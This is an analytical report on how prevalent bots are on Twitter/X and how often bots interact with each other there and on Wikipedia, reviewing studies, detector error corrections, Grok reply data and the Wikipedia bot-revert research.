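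Even these limits depend on the human labels being correct. Varol and colleagues suspected that very sophisticated bots had fooled the labellers, which would make 15% too low. They also found errors in the other direction, because the classifier tended to give high scores to people who tweeted in several languages, retweeted a great deal or posted through apps connected to other sites. The study is good evidence that bots were a minority of regular English-language tweeters in 2015, but it doesn't show whether they were nearer 5% or 20%.

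### Links, tweets and heated events

Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) counted links instead of accounts. The researchers listed 2,315 of the websites that Twitter users linked to most, then randomly sampled about 1.2 million tweets with links to those sites, posted by English-language users between 27 July and 11 September 2017. They used Botometer to identify suspected bots, which had posted 66% of the links.

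Suspected bots posted 90% of links to adult sites, 76% of those to sports sites, 66% of those to news sites and 62% of those to celebrity sites. Among news sites, the share was 89% for aggregators, which republish stories from elsewhere, and 57% for outlets that featured politics prominently. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of all links to news sites, compared with 6% for the 500 most active humans.

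If 9% to 15% of accounts were bots, they would have had to post links 11 to 20 times as often as people to account for 66% of the links. That is plausible, because many automated accounts exist to post links to new articles or products. Pew's suspected bots also included partly automated accounts, so a newspaper whose staff used scheduling software could have been counted as one.

Pew cited an accuracy of about 86% for Botometer, but that figure is for accounts, and correcting the estimate for links would require error rates for links. A wrongly flagged account that posts hundreds of links affects the estimate hundreds of times as much as one that posts a single link. Twitter suspended the flagged accounts at nearly five times the rate of the others, which provides some independent support for the labels. Pew didn't measure how many people saw or clicked the links.

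For tweets in general, the difference between bots and people seems to be much smaller. Ferrara lists two election studies that report both the share of accounts and the share of content:

- 2016 US presidential election: bots were about 14.4% of accounts and produced 18.45% of the content.
- 2018 US midterms: bots were 21.1% of accounts and produced 30.6% of the tweets.

These figures imply that the average bot posted 1.3 times as much as the average human account in the first case and 1.6 times as much in the second.

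From these and other studies, Ferrara estimated that about 12.5% of all Twitter accounts, plus or minus two points, engaged in spam, and that spam made up at least 20% of content. The narrow margin is hard to justify because the studies mostly counted bots, not spammers, and most covered elections, a referendum or the pandemic, so their average doesn't describe Twitter on an ordinary day.

Ng and Carley's 20% estimate has the same limitation, though it draws on a much larger dataset. They combined about 5 billion tweets from some 200 million users who discussed seven subjects: elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*, the coronavirus, and the campaign to reopen America during the pandemic. BotHunter, the Carnegie Mellon detector, classed an average of about 20% of users as bots, with a peak of 43% for the 2020 US elections. The paper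 appeared in 2025, but the events it dates are from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

Ng and Carley called their 20% estimate consistent with Musk's, but Musk was talking about Twitter's users in general, whereas they counted people and bots that had joined particular discussions. They wrote that general samples usually contain a smaller share of bots than political ones. Their sample of 200 million users also does not remove the detector's errors. If BotHunter had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on these users, the corrected average would be 12.5%.

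### How the estimates fit together

| Source | Period | What it counted | Automated or false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Late 2021 | Monetizable daily users that broke spam rules | Under 5% |
| Varol and colleagues | Late 2015 | English-language accounts averaging at least one tweet a day | 9–15% |
| Ng and Carley | 2019 and 2020 for the dated events | Users discussing seven subjects | About 20% on average, 43% at most |
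| Similarweb | 2022 | US content, if 5% of daily users were bots | 20.8–29.2% |
| Pew Research Center | Summer 2017 | Links to popular websites | 66% |

An estimate that 9% to 15% of accounts that tweet regularly are bots is compatible with an estimate of under 5% for all accounts that log in, because most people who open Twitter don't post. Similarweb estimated that only 19% of real, logged-in US users created any content on a given day. If 5 of every 100 daily users were bots that all posted, and 19 were people who posted, bots would make up 5 of the 24 posting accounts, or 20.8%.

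Similarweb used the same arithmetic to estimate the share of content that bots create. If each bot produces as much as each person who posts, that share is 20.8%. Similarweb's upper figure of 29.2% assumes that each bot produces 1.57 times as much, a ratio it took from another study (5 × 1.57 = 7.85, and 7.85 / 26.85 = 29.2%).

Both percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured from bot content. Twitter had said "fewer than 5%", and if the real number was 2%, the lower estimate would drop from 20.8% to 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that every bot posts every day, but Ferrara notes that fake followers are often inactive.

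Different populations therefore explain much of the gap between 5% and 66%, and different definitions explain some of the rest. Musk and Twitter disagreed more directly, since the version of Musk's claim that Similarweb tested was about the same daily users as Twitter's claim. Outsiders could not resolve the disagreement without Twitter's private data, and Musk later bought the company.

### What X removes, and what it allows

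Many of the newer numbers come from X, formerly Twitter, and count the accounts it has removed. These counts were large even before Musk bought the company. Morris (2018) reported that Twitter had suspended 70 million accounts in May and June of that year, as many as a million on some days. Fortune (2024) reported that X suspended 464 million accounts for spam in the first half of 2024, and another 5.3 million for other reasons. X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* excludes spam and platform manipulation from its totals for other violations.

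Wifredo Fernández, a government affairs executive at X, told British MPs in March 2026 that the company had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. The headline of Cluley (2026), *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*, implies 2025, but the text gives the year as 2024. According to Briefly's *X suspends 800m accounts in one year*, Fernández also said that X had taken down several hundred million more accounts in the latter part of 2025.

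During 2026, X also announced several smaller operations:

- April: Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that the company was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute and that the number was rising, as Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reported.
- July: Bier announced the removal of 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) collected the posts.
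- August: X reported finding about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. Only 200 of them had posted against AI, the part that made the headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

In another operation, X removed 1.7 million accounts for spam in replies, according to Moneyoval.

Bier said most of the 42,000 accounts had posted "thought-leadership slop" about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotion from AI companies. Some spammers had generated replies with Grok, X's chatbot, until X blocked the method. One operator had changed tactics 40 times in six months. X also caught at least one person by mistake, a user who complained of a spam notice, asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later.

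X allows some automation. Bier objected to AI that engages with users "without a human in the loop", but a month later X launched an API for businesses that want automated agents to answer their customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). These agents are bots in the sense used here, so X would still have bots even if it removed every account that broke its rules. X has also charged new accounts to post and interact, according to Ng and Carley. A fee makes disposable accounts more expensive, whether a person or a program runs them.

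### Why removals don't give a percentage

The 800 million accounts that X suspended in 2024 are about three and a half times the 229 million daily users Twitter had in 2022. They can't all have been part of the daily audience at once. A removal count is a flow over a period, while prevalence is the share present at one time, and the link between them is how long each account survives:

accounts present at one time = accounts removed per day × average days before removal

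In 2024, X removed about 2.2 million accounts a day. If those accounts lasted an hour on average, about 90,000 of them would have been on the site at any moment, and if they lasted 30 days, about 66 million. The removal rate is consistent with both figures, and neither includes bots that X never caught.

A rise in removals is just as hard to interpret. Spammers may have opened more accounts, or X may have become better at finding them. If a spammer opens ten accounts in a row and loses each one, the count rises by ten, although only one account was active at a time. The count also includes fake and spam accounts that people run by hand.

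Even X's own numbers don't form a consistent series. At Bier's figure of 208 suspensions a minute, the "ban wave" of April 2026 would have removed about 300,000 accounts a day. Fernández's figure for 2024 averages about 1,500 a minute, seven times as many. Bier was probably counting a narrower group of accounts, so we can't tell from the two numbers whether X had become stricter or more lenient.

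### What outsiders can still measure

Since free API access ended in 2023, researchers have been unable to repeat Varol and colleagues' study cheaply. They can still study smaller samples, but usually only to answer narrower questions. For GZERO Media's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets*, the company Cyabra analysed the accounts that interacted with five of Musk's posts about the race between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. It classed roughly 20% of them as bots. This figure can't be generalised to the whole site because the sample included only accounts that interacted with political posts by X's owner.

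NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that assessed how well platforms block the creation of fake accounts and remove the accounts and their activity. Such a test can provide evidence of how long fake accounts survive, which removal counts don't show. But commercial fake accounts may be easier or harder to catch than other bots, and knowing how long they survive isn't enough to estimate how many there are.

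Bier reported that X removed 42,000 accounts run by language models in July 2026, but did not give a percentage. That would be about 0.02% of Twitter's daily users in 2022. This figure relies on an old user total, and it is a minimum for this type of bot because it excludes accounts that X had missed or already removed. The older percentages don't measure the share of accounts run by language models, because their data come from 2022 or earlier and their detectors did not separate these accounts from simpler bots.

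## Counting replies between bots

How often bots on X reply to one another depends on how many there are, how much they post and whom they address, so an exact count of the bots would not be enough to determine it. Researchers can judge whether an observed share of bot-to-bot replies is high or low by comparing it with the share expected by chance.

### The random-mixing expectation

If actors chose their targets without regard to who is a bot, the share of bot-to-bot exchanges would be the product of two other shares:

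expected bot-to-bot share = (share of actions by bots) × (share of actions aimed at bots)

Suppose bots write half the posts and half the replies on a site, and every post is equally likely to attract a reply. Bots then send half the replies and receive half of them, so 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of replies are bot-to-bot. Another 25% go from bots to people, 25% from people to bots, and 25% from people to people. Three-quarters of the replies therefore involve at least one person, even though bots write half of everything on the site.

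Both shares in the formula are shares of actions, not accounts. If 10% of accounts are bots, squaring that share gives 1%, which is right only if bots act and attract responses at the same rate as people.

A result above the expectation means that bots address other bots more often than people do. It doesn't prove that anyone coordinated them, since bots that repost everything with a certain hashtag will often repost each other because they all use it.

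### Where the 2% figure comes from

*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines, reports that 76% of Twitter interactions were human-human, 19% bot-human, 3% human-bot and 2% bot-bot. These figures come from one study of one political event, but readers could easily take them for an average across the site because they appear in a general description of Twitter's bots, soon after the estimate that 9% to 15% of users are bots.

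*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) covers the Twitter discussion of the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. Between 22 September and 3 October, the researchers collected nearly 4 million posts from almost 1 million users. They classed nearly one in three of these users as bots, which together wrote 23.6% of the posts.

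Stella and colleagues (2018) used their own detector to label accounts. They explained in their *Supplementary Information* that Twitter's limits on data requests restricted Botometer to a few thousand accounts, and that Botometer could not score suspended or deleted accounts.

Each tie in the data runs from the account that retweets, replies or mentions to the account that receives the action. Bots therefore made 21% of the actions (19% + 2%) and received 5% (3% + 2%). The table compares the published split with the one that random mixing would produce from those two totals.

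| Actor and target | Observed | Random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 76% | 75.05% |
| Bot to human | 19% | 19.95% |
| Human to bot | 3% | 3.95% |
| Bot to bot | 2% | 1.05% |

The observed 2% is about twice the expected 1.05%. Because the published figures are whole percentages, the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 2.4. The difference also appears in the share of actions directed at bots, which was 9.5% for bots and 3.8% for people.

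One user in three was a bot, so squaring the bots' share of accounts would predict that 11% of interactions are bot-to-bot. That is more than five times the observed figure, because hardly anyone responded to the bots.

Retweets made up 74% of the bot-to-human interactions and mentions 25%, which leaves about 1% for replies. Most of the 19% was therefore bots reposting what people had written, not the reverse, and little of it was conversation. But bots wrote 38.8% of all the replies in the discussion, far more than their share of other posts, so a breakdown of replies alone might look quite different.

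### A larger share with a weaker preference

*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) found far more bot-to-bot activity in another political discussion, tweets about the climate group Extinction Rebellion during protests in November and December 2019. The study combined Botometer with its own models and classed 48% of 93,499 accounts as bots. Of the bots' retweets, 71% were of other bots, and these bot-to-bot retweets made up 35% of all retweets.

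That is more than 17 times the Catalan figure, but people in this discussion retweeted bots a great deal too: 54% of human retweets were of bots. If 35% of all retweets were bot-to-bot and these were 71% of the bots' retweets, bots made about 49% of all retweets. Adding the human retweets of bots, about 62% of retweets had a bot as their target. Random mixing then predicts

0.49 × 0.62 ≈ 31%

The observed 35% is only about 1.1 times the share expected by chance. Retweets between bots were common in the Extinction Rebellion data mostly because bots, or accounts labelled as bots, were so numerous. In the Catalonia data, such exchanges were rare but exceeded the chance level by a larger factor. The share of exchanges between bots better measures how much activity has no person on either side, while the ratio to chance shows whether bots interact disproportionately with other bots.

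These counts depend heavily on which accounts are labeled as bots. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.65 on Botometer's probability scale. Raising it to 0.75 lowered the bots' share of retweets only from 51% to 48%, but both figures could still be wrong if the detector gives very high scores to many people. An earlier version of the paper, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), compared the higher bot activity it found with the 19% from Catalonia. That figure excludes bots' actions toward other bots, so 21% would have been the fairer comparison.

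Gilani and colleagues had four students label 3,535 accounts that were active in April 2016 as bots or humans, instead of using detection software. More than 75% of the bots' retweets were of other bots, compared with less than a third of the humans' retweets. But the accounts labelled as bots included those of CNN, Fox News and MTV, which relied on scheduling tools, so one news organisation retweeting another would count as a bot-to-bot exchange. The researchers also deliberately included an unusually large number of accounts with huge followings, so these proportions can't describe Twitter in general.

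### Errors at both ends

A bot-to-bot label is correct only if the labels of both accounts are correct, so detector errors do more damage to pairs than to single accounts. Take a site where 5% of accounts are bots, bots are as active as people, and everyone chooses targets at random. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would sort a million exchanges like this:

| Actual pair | Exchanges | Chance that both accounts are flagged | Flagged as bot-to-bot |
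|---|---|---|---|
| Two bots | 2,500 | 0.90 × 0.90 | 2,025 |
| One bot, one person | 95,000 | 0.90 × 0.05 | 4,275 |
| Two people | 902,500 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 2,256 |

The detector flags 8,556 exchanges as bot-to-bot, or 0.86% of the total, when the true share is 0.25%. Only about 24% of the flagged exchanges are actually between two bots. Slightly more are between two people, because human pairs are so much more common that even a 1-in-400 chance of mistaking both people for bots produces many false flags.

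With independent errors, the correction for single accounts has an equivalent for pairs. Let q be the share of exchanges flagged at both ends, and let qA and qT be the shares in which the actor and the target, respectively, are flagged. The corrected bot-to-bot share is then

p = (q − (1 − Sp) × (qA + qT) + (1 − Sp)²) / (Se + Sp − 1)²

In the example, this gives (0.00856 − 0.00925 + 0.0025) / 0.7225, or 0.25%. The denominator is the square of the one for single accounts, so a mediocre detector causes much larger errors here. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.70, the denominator is 0.16, and each percentage point of error in the flagged share becomes more than six points in the corrected share.

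The formula rules out some error rates for the Catalan data. If the specificity were 0.95, false alarms alone would explain all the actions apparently aimed at bots, so there could be no interactions between bots, yet the formula would still put them at 1.3% of the total. The detector's specificity must therefore have been higher on the accounts that received most of the actions. With a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.90, the bot-to-bot share stays at about 2.0%, but the share expected from random mixing falls from 1.05% to 0.74%. Bots would then interact with each other nearly three times as often as chance predicts. Correcting for random mistakes raises this ratio because they blur the difference between bots and people.

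In practice, detectors' mistakes are often systematic. Botometer tended to give high scores to people who tweet in several languages. A detector with the same tendency could wrongly flag many people in bilingual Catalonia, and since those people retweet each other, it would report a cluster of bots talking among themselves. Botometer also scored accounts partly on whom they retweeted, so an account could be more likely to be labelled a bot if it retweeted bots. That could have produced some of the apparent preference in the Extinction Rebellion study, which relied partly on Botometer.

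A detector can also fail completely on an unfamiliar sample. When Gilani and colleagues ran Botometer on their hand-labelled accounts, it correctly classified 707 of 1,525 bots (46% sensitivity) and 1,067 of 2,010 people (53% specificity), which is no better than chance. Any bot-to-bot share calculated from those labels would have been meaningless and impossible to correct.

### Stars, trees and central people

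Ng and Carley examined the accounts that each of 200 million Twitter users had contact with through replies, quotes, mentions or retweets. On average, 9.66% of a bot's contacts were bots, compared with 7.31% of a person's.

Bots had about 1.3 times as large a share of bots among their contacts as people did, which is a mild form of homophily, the tendency of like to associate with like. Ng and Carley concluded that bots violate homophily because over 90% of their contacts were people, but people were also the great majority of everyone else's contacts. Bots' share of contacts was well below 20% for both groups, although Ng and Carley classed 20% of users as bots, so bots again attracted less contact than their numbers would suggest. These percentages count contacts, not exchanges, and an account that someone retweeted once counts as much as one they retweeted a hundred times.

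Ng and Carley also drew the networks around the most frequent communicators in their data on Asian elections. The bots formed stars, in which a tightly connected core sends out messages and accounts around the edge repeat them. The human networks looked more like trees, in which messages pass from one layer of contacts to the next. Accounts set up to amplify a few others would probably form a star, and the ties within its core can be between bots. The diagrams cover only some very active accounts in one dataset, so they don't show how common such stars are.

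Other bots focus on popular people. In the Catalan data, Stella and colleagues examined a core of about 12,000 users with strong ties, meaning at least one retweet plus a reply or mention. The people who received the most attention from bots also tended to receive the most from other people, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the ties at random while preserving how many ties accounts had. Within this core, bots in the pro-independence camp had no ties to bots in the opposing camp. The bots were boosting popular people on their own side rather than arguing with the other side's bots.

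Bots can also connect people to one another. Gilani and colleagues mapped retweets and quotes around accounts with about 100,000 followers, then removed the bots. The remaining human network was loosely connected, with many small fragments. Much of the bots' activity consisted of passing material from one person to another, which an estimate of bot-to-bot exchanges would leave out.

### Bots that answer trigger words

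Some bots don't check whether they are answering a person. In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) studied "trigger bots", which reply only when somebody posts a particular word. In March 2024, they used an X account to post short messages such as "I need help with my metamask account", each containing one of ten trigger words. MetaMask is a cryptocurrency wallet, and thieves often target its users.

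Over 30 days, 2,647 accounts sent 4,452 replies. Nearly half of the accounts posed as technical support and tried to steal money or login details. Others sold pirated television or illegal drugs, or promised cash gifts, and 247 offered ordinary services such as logo design. Human annotators classed 96% of the accounts that remained active as bots.

The bait was also automated, with a program writing each message and adding a long numerical timestamp that would have looked odd to a human reader. The exchanges were therefore in effect between machines, although researchers had arranged them. Some of the accounts that offered ordinary services stopped responding once the bait account was recognized as fake, which suggests that people ran at least part of that group.

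Trigger words could also cause bots to reply to each other. Fake support replies often contain an email address that includes "metamask", which is itself a trigger word. Among the fake support accounts, 39.9% of replies answered another reply rather than an original post, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary services. Some of these could be bots answering bots, but people could also have written the replies being answered. Akhtar and colleagues also collected up to 100 recent replies from each account and found that they were sent to more than 84,000 other users. They described these users as potential victims and labelled only the accounts that had replied to the bait, so their data can't be used to count the bots among the recipients.

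The fake support accounts also had automated followers. A typical follower had posted once and followed about 250 accounts. Having followers makes a bot look established, but following involves no conversation, so a study that counted follows as exchanges would greatly overstate how much bots talk to each other.

The experiment shows that automated replies to automated posts are easy to provoke. It can't be used to estimate their share of replies on X, because the researchers chose words they already knew would attract bots.

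### Replies from a declared AI account

Grok, the chatbot built into X, replies publicly when a user mentions its account. Because the account is openly a bot, researchers can identify one side of these exchanges without a detector. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 threads with 1,098,394 posts from March to early October 2025. Threads with three posts were the most common, but some ran to about 4,000.

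Other users responded less to Grok than to each other. Excluding the first post in each thread, human posts averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies, compared with 38.8 and 2.55 for Grok's. Because a few popular threads can distort these averages, the researchers also compared posts within the same thread and found that Grok's received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies.

Migliarini and colleagues suggested that Grok lacks the identity and emotion that make people want to respond. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that people who get a satisfactory answer may have nothing to add. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 requests and the replies to them, found that 54.4% of requests were for context or for help in checking a claim.

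Fewer replies mean fewer chances for a long chain of machine responses to start. Some exchanges with Grok are long, but a person who keeps asking questions produces the same back-and-forth pattern as two programs replying to each other. The dataset describes the other accounts by features such as follower count and verification status, which don't reveal whether software runs them. Some requests probably came from bots, since spammers had used Grok to generate replies.

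### What an adequate study would need

To measure bot-to-bot exchanges on X, researchers would need complete threads. Gilani and colleagues used a public stream of about 1% of tweets. If that sample is random, it captures both a reply and the post it answers for only about one in 10,000 such pairs, and longer chains are almost certain to have gaps. Researchers would also need to save the threads quickly. By the end of 2024, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the accounts in each of the three malicious groups that had answered the bait in March, so a later collection would have missed most of them.

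Researchers would then need to label both accounts in each exchange, with a separate category for hybrid accounts. The labels should not depend on whom an account talks to, since that is what the study measures. Reply speed alone isn't enough to identify bots. In *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of requests for fact-checks, Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds, but more than 80% of the fake support bots in the trigger-word study left gaps of five minutes or more between replies.

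View counts matter because many automated replies have almost no audience. In *Asking Grok*, the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. The much higher average of 38.8 likes in GrokSet probably reflects a few very popular answers and differences between the samples. If 10% of a site's replies were bot-to-bot and each had 10 views, while every other reply had 100, bot-to-bot replies would account for about 1% of views.

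Collecting such data on a large scale is now very expensive. Ng and Carley calculated that, at X's 2025 price of $5,000 for a million tweets a month, collecting their 5 billion tweets again would cost $25 million and take 416 years.

A much smaller study could still give a useful answer. If 2% of exchanges are bot-to-bot, an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 would usually fall between about 1% and 3%. One person could label the 2,000 accounts in those exchanges in about 19 hours, working at the pace of Varol and colleagues' volunteers. But unreliable labels would be a bigger problem than sample size. Pairs of those volunteers agreed on only 75% of accounts. At that rate, two coders would agree on both accounts in only 56% of exchanges, assuming their disagreements were independent.

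## Wikipedia: bots undoing other bots' edits

Bot labels are much more reliable on Wikipedia than on X, which makes interactions between bots easier to count. People who run bots on Wikipedia must give them separate accounts. On English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group must approve each task before a bot may edit articles, and most approved bots have a "bot" flag in the site's database. Every edit is public, along with its time, its author and often a short summary. This includes reverts, which undo edits by restoring an earlier version of the page. Researchers can therefore see who undid whose edit, and whether either was a bot, without using a bot detector.

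Identifying bots still takes some work, because they often lose their flag when they retire and the database kept no record of this before November 2011. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) combined current flags, past flags and lists kept by editors to find 6,522 bot accounts, some of which, such as ArticleGrinder, don't have "bot" in their names. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) relied more on names and began with 6,627 suspected bots. Most of those checked by hand turned out to be people or vandals, and the study kept 1,549. Some people may also run scripts from ordinary accounts. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing on Wikipedia, describes a search for such edits on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database.

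### How much of the editing bots do

Bots made about 15% of edits across all language editions in 2014, according to earlier research that Tsvetkova and colleagues cited. In small and endangered languages, they made more than half of edits, and sometimes nearly all, mostly by adding links. Yet bots usually made up less than 0.1% of an edition's editors.

The newest figure is also about 15%. It appears in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a study of English Wikipedia up to July 2025, which took it from older work. The true share may have changed since 2014.

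Bots have also written whole articles. Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia* notes their effect on the Swedish and Cebuano editions. One bot, Lsjbot, had written 2.7 million articles by 2014, mainly about living things and places. It doesn't use a language model, so its articles don't count as AI-written.

### The count behind the "bot wars"

*Even Good Bots Fight* (PLOS ONE, 2017) covered 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to about 2010. The researchers computed a hash for each version of an article, a short code that is the same whenever two texts are identical. If the hash after an edit matched an earlier one, the edit had restored that earlier version, and they counted it as a revert of whoever had made the first edit after that version. They excluded self-reverts and reverts between a bot and its owner.

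The table gives the results for three editions.

| Edition | Bot-to-bot reverts per bot | Bot-to-bot reverts per 1,000 edits | Human-to-human reverts per person | Human-to-human reverts per 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 2 | 3 | 79 |
| German | 24 | 4 | 2 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 6 | 2 | 66 |

The first column, which drew the most attention, largely reflects how much bots edit. Per edit, people on English Wikipedia reverted each other about 40 times as often as bots did. Counting per edit also changes the ranking of languages, since German bots had the fewest reverts per bot of the three but reverted each other twice as often per edit as English bots.

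Timing and reciprocity seemed to be better evidence of conflict. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, while those between two people clustered around gaps of two minutes, 24 hours or a year. Reverts between some pairs of bots continued for years. On English Wikipedia, 46% of the bot pairs with any reverts had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs.

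For pairs with more than five reverts, Tsvetkova and colleagues also calculated two measures:

imbalance = |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂)

reciprocity = turning points / (r₁ + r₂ − 1)

Here r₁ is the number of times the first account reverted the second, r₂ is the number of times the second reverted the first, and a turning point is a switch from one account reverting to the other reverting. If A reverts B three times and B then reverts A three times, the imbalance is 0 and the reciprocity is 1/5, or 0.2. If they alternate instead, the imbalance is still 0 but the reciprocity is 5/5, or 1. Bots generally had more balanced and more reciprocal histories than people.

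These calculations pooled all the articles on which two accounts had met, so a pair could count as reciprocal if A reverted B on one page and B reverted A on an unrelated page a year later. On English Wikipedia, 319 bots shared some 33,000 reverts, so the same pairs met repeatedly, whereas four million people with an average of three reverts each would seldom meet twice. Much of the bots' extra reciprocity could therefore result from their higher number of reverts per account.

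Tsvetkova and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the reverts as disagreement, which they blamed on bot owners having no formal way to coordinate. Their co-author Taha Yasseri called the interactions "rather antagonistic" in an interview, *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*. Halfaker reviewed the paper in *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Halfaker objected that the paper never examined what the reverts had changed, and pointed out that the Bot Approvals Group and similar bodies in other languages already supervised bots.

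### A revert that only looks like a fight

Geiger and Halfaker traced one case involving Xqbot and DarknessBot, two bots that the original authors had mentioned to reporters as an example of conflict. The page is a redirect, which only forwards readers to another title.

1. On 6 July 2008, an editor renamed the article "Japan-United States relations", replacing the hyphen with a longer dash to follow the style guide. The page at the old title became a redirect to the new one.
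2. On 15 February 2009, a second editor put spaces around the dash. The old page now forwarded readers to a title that forwarded them again, which Wikipedians call a double redirect. Within five hours, Xqbot pointed the old page straight to the title with spaces.
3. On 15 September 2009, a third editor removed the spaces. This created another double redirect, and DarknessBot fixed it by pointing the old page to the title without spaces.

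DarknessBot's edit left the page exactly as it had been before Xqbot's, so the hashes match and the method records one bot reverting another. But both bots were running the same open-source code to do the same job, and either would have made the other's edit. Any disagreement was between the second and third editors, who may just have been following different versions of the style guide. Because other redirects also needed updating, this renaming led to 25 bot-to-bot reverts within a few minutes.

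Links between languages multiplied the effect. Until 2013, each article's text listed links to its counterparts in other languages. When somebody renamed an article, bots updated the links in the other editions, and if somebody restored the old title, bots changed them back. This could explain why Tsvetkova and colleagues found that the articles with the most bot-to-bot reverts, such as those on Uzbekistan and Niels Bohr, tended to be the same across languages. They took the pattern as a sign of fighting between language editions.

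The largest burst of bot-to-bot reverts came after the study's data ended. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. Wikidata had begun storing the links between languages centrally, and Addbot was deleting the old lists of links, a task the Bot Approvals Group had discussed and approved in advance.

### Sorting the reverts by purpose

To find out how typical such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 bot-to-bot reverts from seven language editions, covering 2001 to 2016. Of these, 561,936 were in articles. Half of the article reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old, and on English Wikipedia the median age was 138 days. About 94% were the only revert between those two bots on that page, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots endlessly revert each other.

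The researchers then classified the reverts by their edit summaries, the notes that editors attach to changes. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative summaries. The researchers looked at individual cases, wrote a text pattern for each kind of task, applied it to the whole dataset and checked random samples of the matches by hand. They repeated this with the remaining reverts until few were left unclassified, and ended up with more than 60 patterns.

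| Type of revert in articles | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing double redirects | 45.2% | 1.8% |
| Maintaining or moving links between languages | 49.4% | 95.5% |
| Other routine work | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| "Revert" in the summary | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Identified fight | 1.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% | 2.6% |

Redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts across the seven languages. Identified fights, reverts with "revert" in their summaries, and unclassified cases together made up 3.5%. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that real conflict accounted for no more than 4%.

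Their preferred estimate was about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. They counted only suspicious reverts made within 180 days of the original edit and involving two bots with more than one revert on the same page. This filter is probably too strict, because it removes about half of the English reverts they had already identified as fights. Nearly all the fights they found were also in English, their own main language, while about 5% of the reverts in Japanese and Portuguese remained unclassified. A range of 0.5% to 4% is easier to defend than 0.5% alone.

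Geiger and Halfaker had each contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. That experience helped them interpret the records, but it may also have made them more sympathetic to how Wikipedia manages bots. They published their code and samples of the classified edits, so other researchers can check their judgements.

Bot-to-bot reverts are also a small part of all editing. They made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles in each of the seven languages. If bots make 15% of all edits, between about one edit in 1,300 and one in 700 is a bot-to-bot revert. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples. It also leaves out cases where one bot changes another's work without exactly restoring an earlier version.

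### Real fights, and what labels leave out

Some of the conflicts between bots were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot kept adding links to lists of mathematical topics in a longer format than necessary, and FrescoBot kept shortening them. There were 41 reverts before anyone noticed and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem.

In a faster case, which began in July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references when it was supposed to add archived copies of dead web pages to them. AnomieBOT put the deleted parts back. The two bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II's edit summaries still said it was rescuing sources, because a bot's summary describes what its developer meant it to do, even when it does something else. Classifying edits by their summaries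 can miss such malfunctions.

The developers had no quarrel in either case. Wikipedians did disagree about whether Mathbot should link to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a term. Dozens of them argued for two months and wrote about 17,500 words. Most of the argument took place on discussion pages, so a count of reverts would miss it.

The Mathbot and CyberBot II sequences were closed loops, because one bot's edit gave the other something to change. Fixing a redirect doesn't create a loop, since the bots have nothing more to do until a person renames the article again. Correct labels identify both accounts as bots in all these cases, but neither the labels nor a comparison with the random-mixing expectation can distinguish a loop from routine maintenance.

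Sometimes a person's decision comes between the two bots' edits. On a page where Wikipedians report vandals to administrators, one bot adds reports and others remove them after an administrator decides what to do. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 bot-to-bot reverts on this page, about 6% of their dataset.

The account a revert appears to target may not be the intended one either. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four bots' edits from January 2019 and found that 71% of reverts undid several edits at once. When people reverted AnomieBOT in an article, they also undid a human edit in 93% of cases. Usually, somebody had made a poor edit, AnomieBOT had tidied its references, and another person had then removed both. Newcomb and Mangane found no conflict between bots, but their small samples could easily have missed something so rare.

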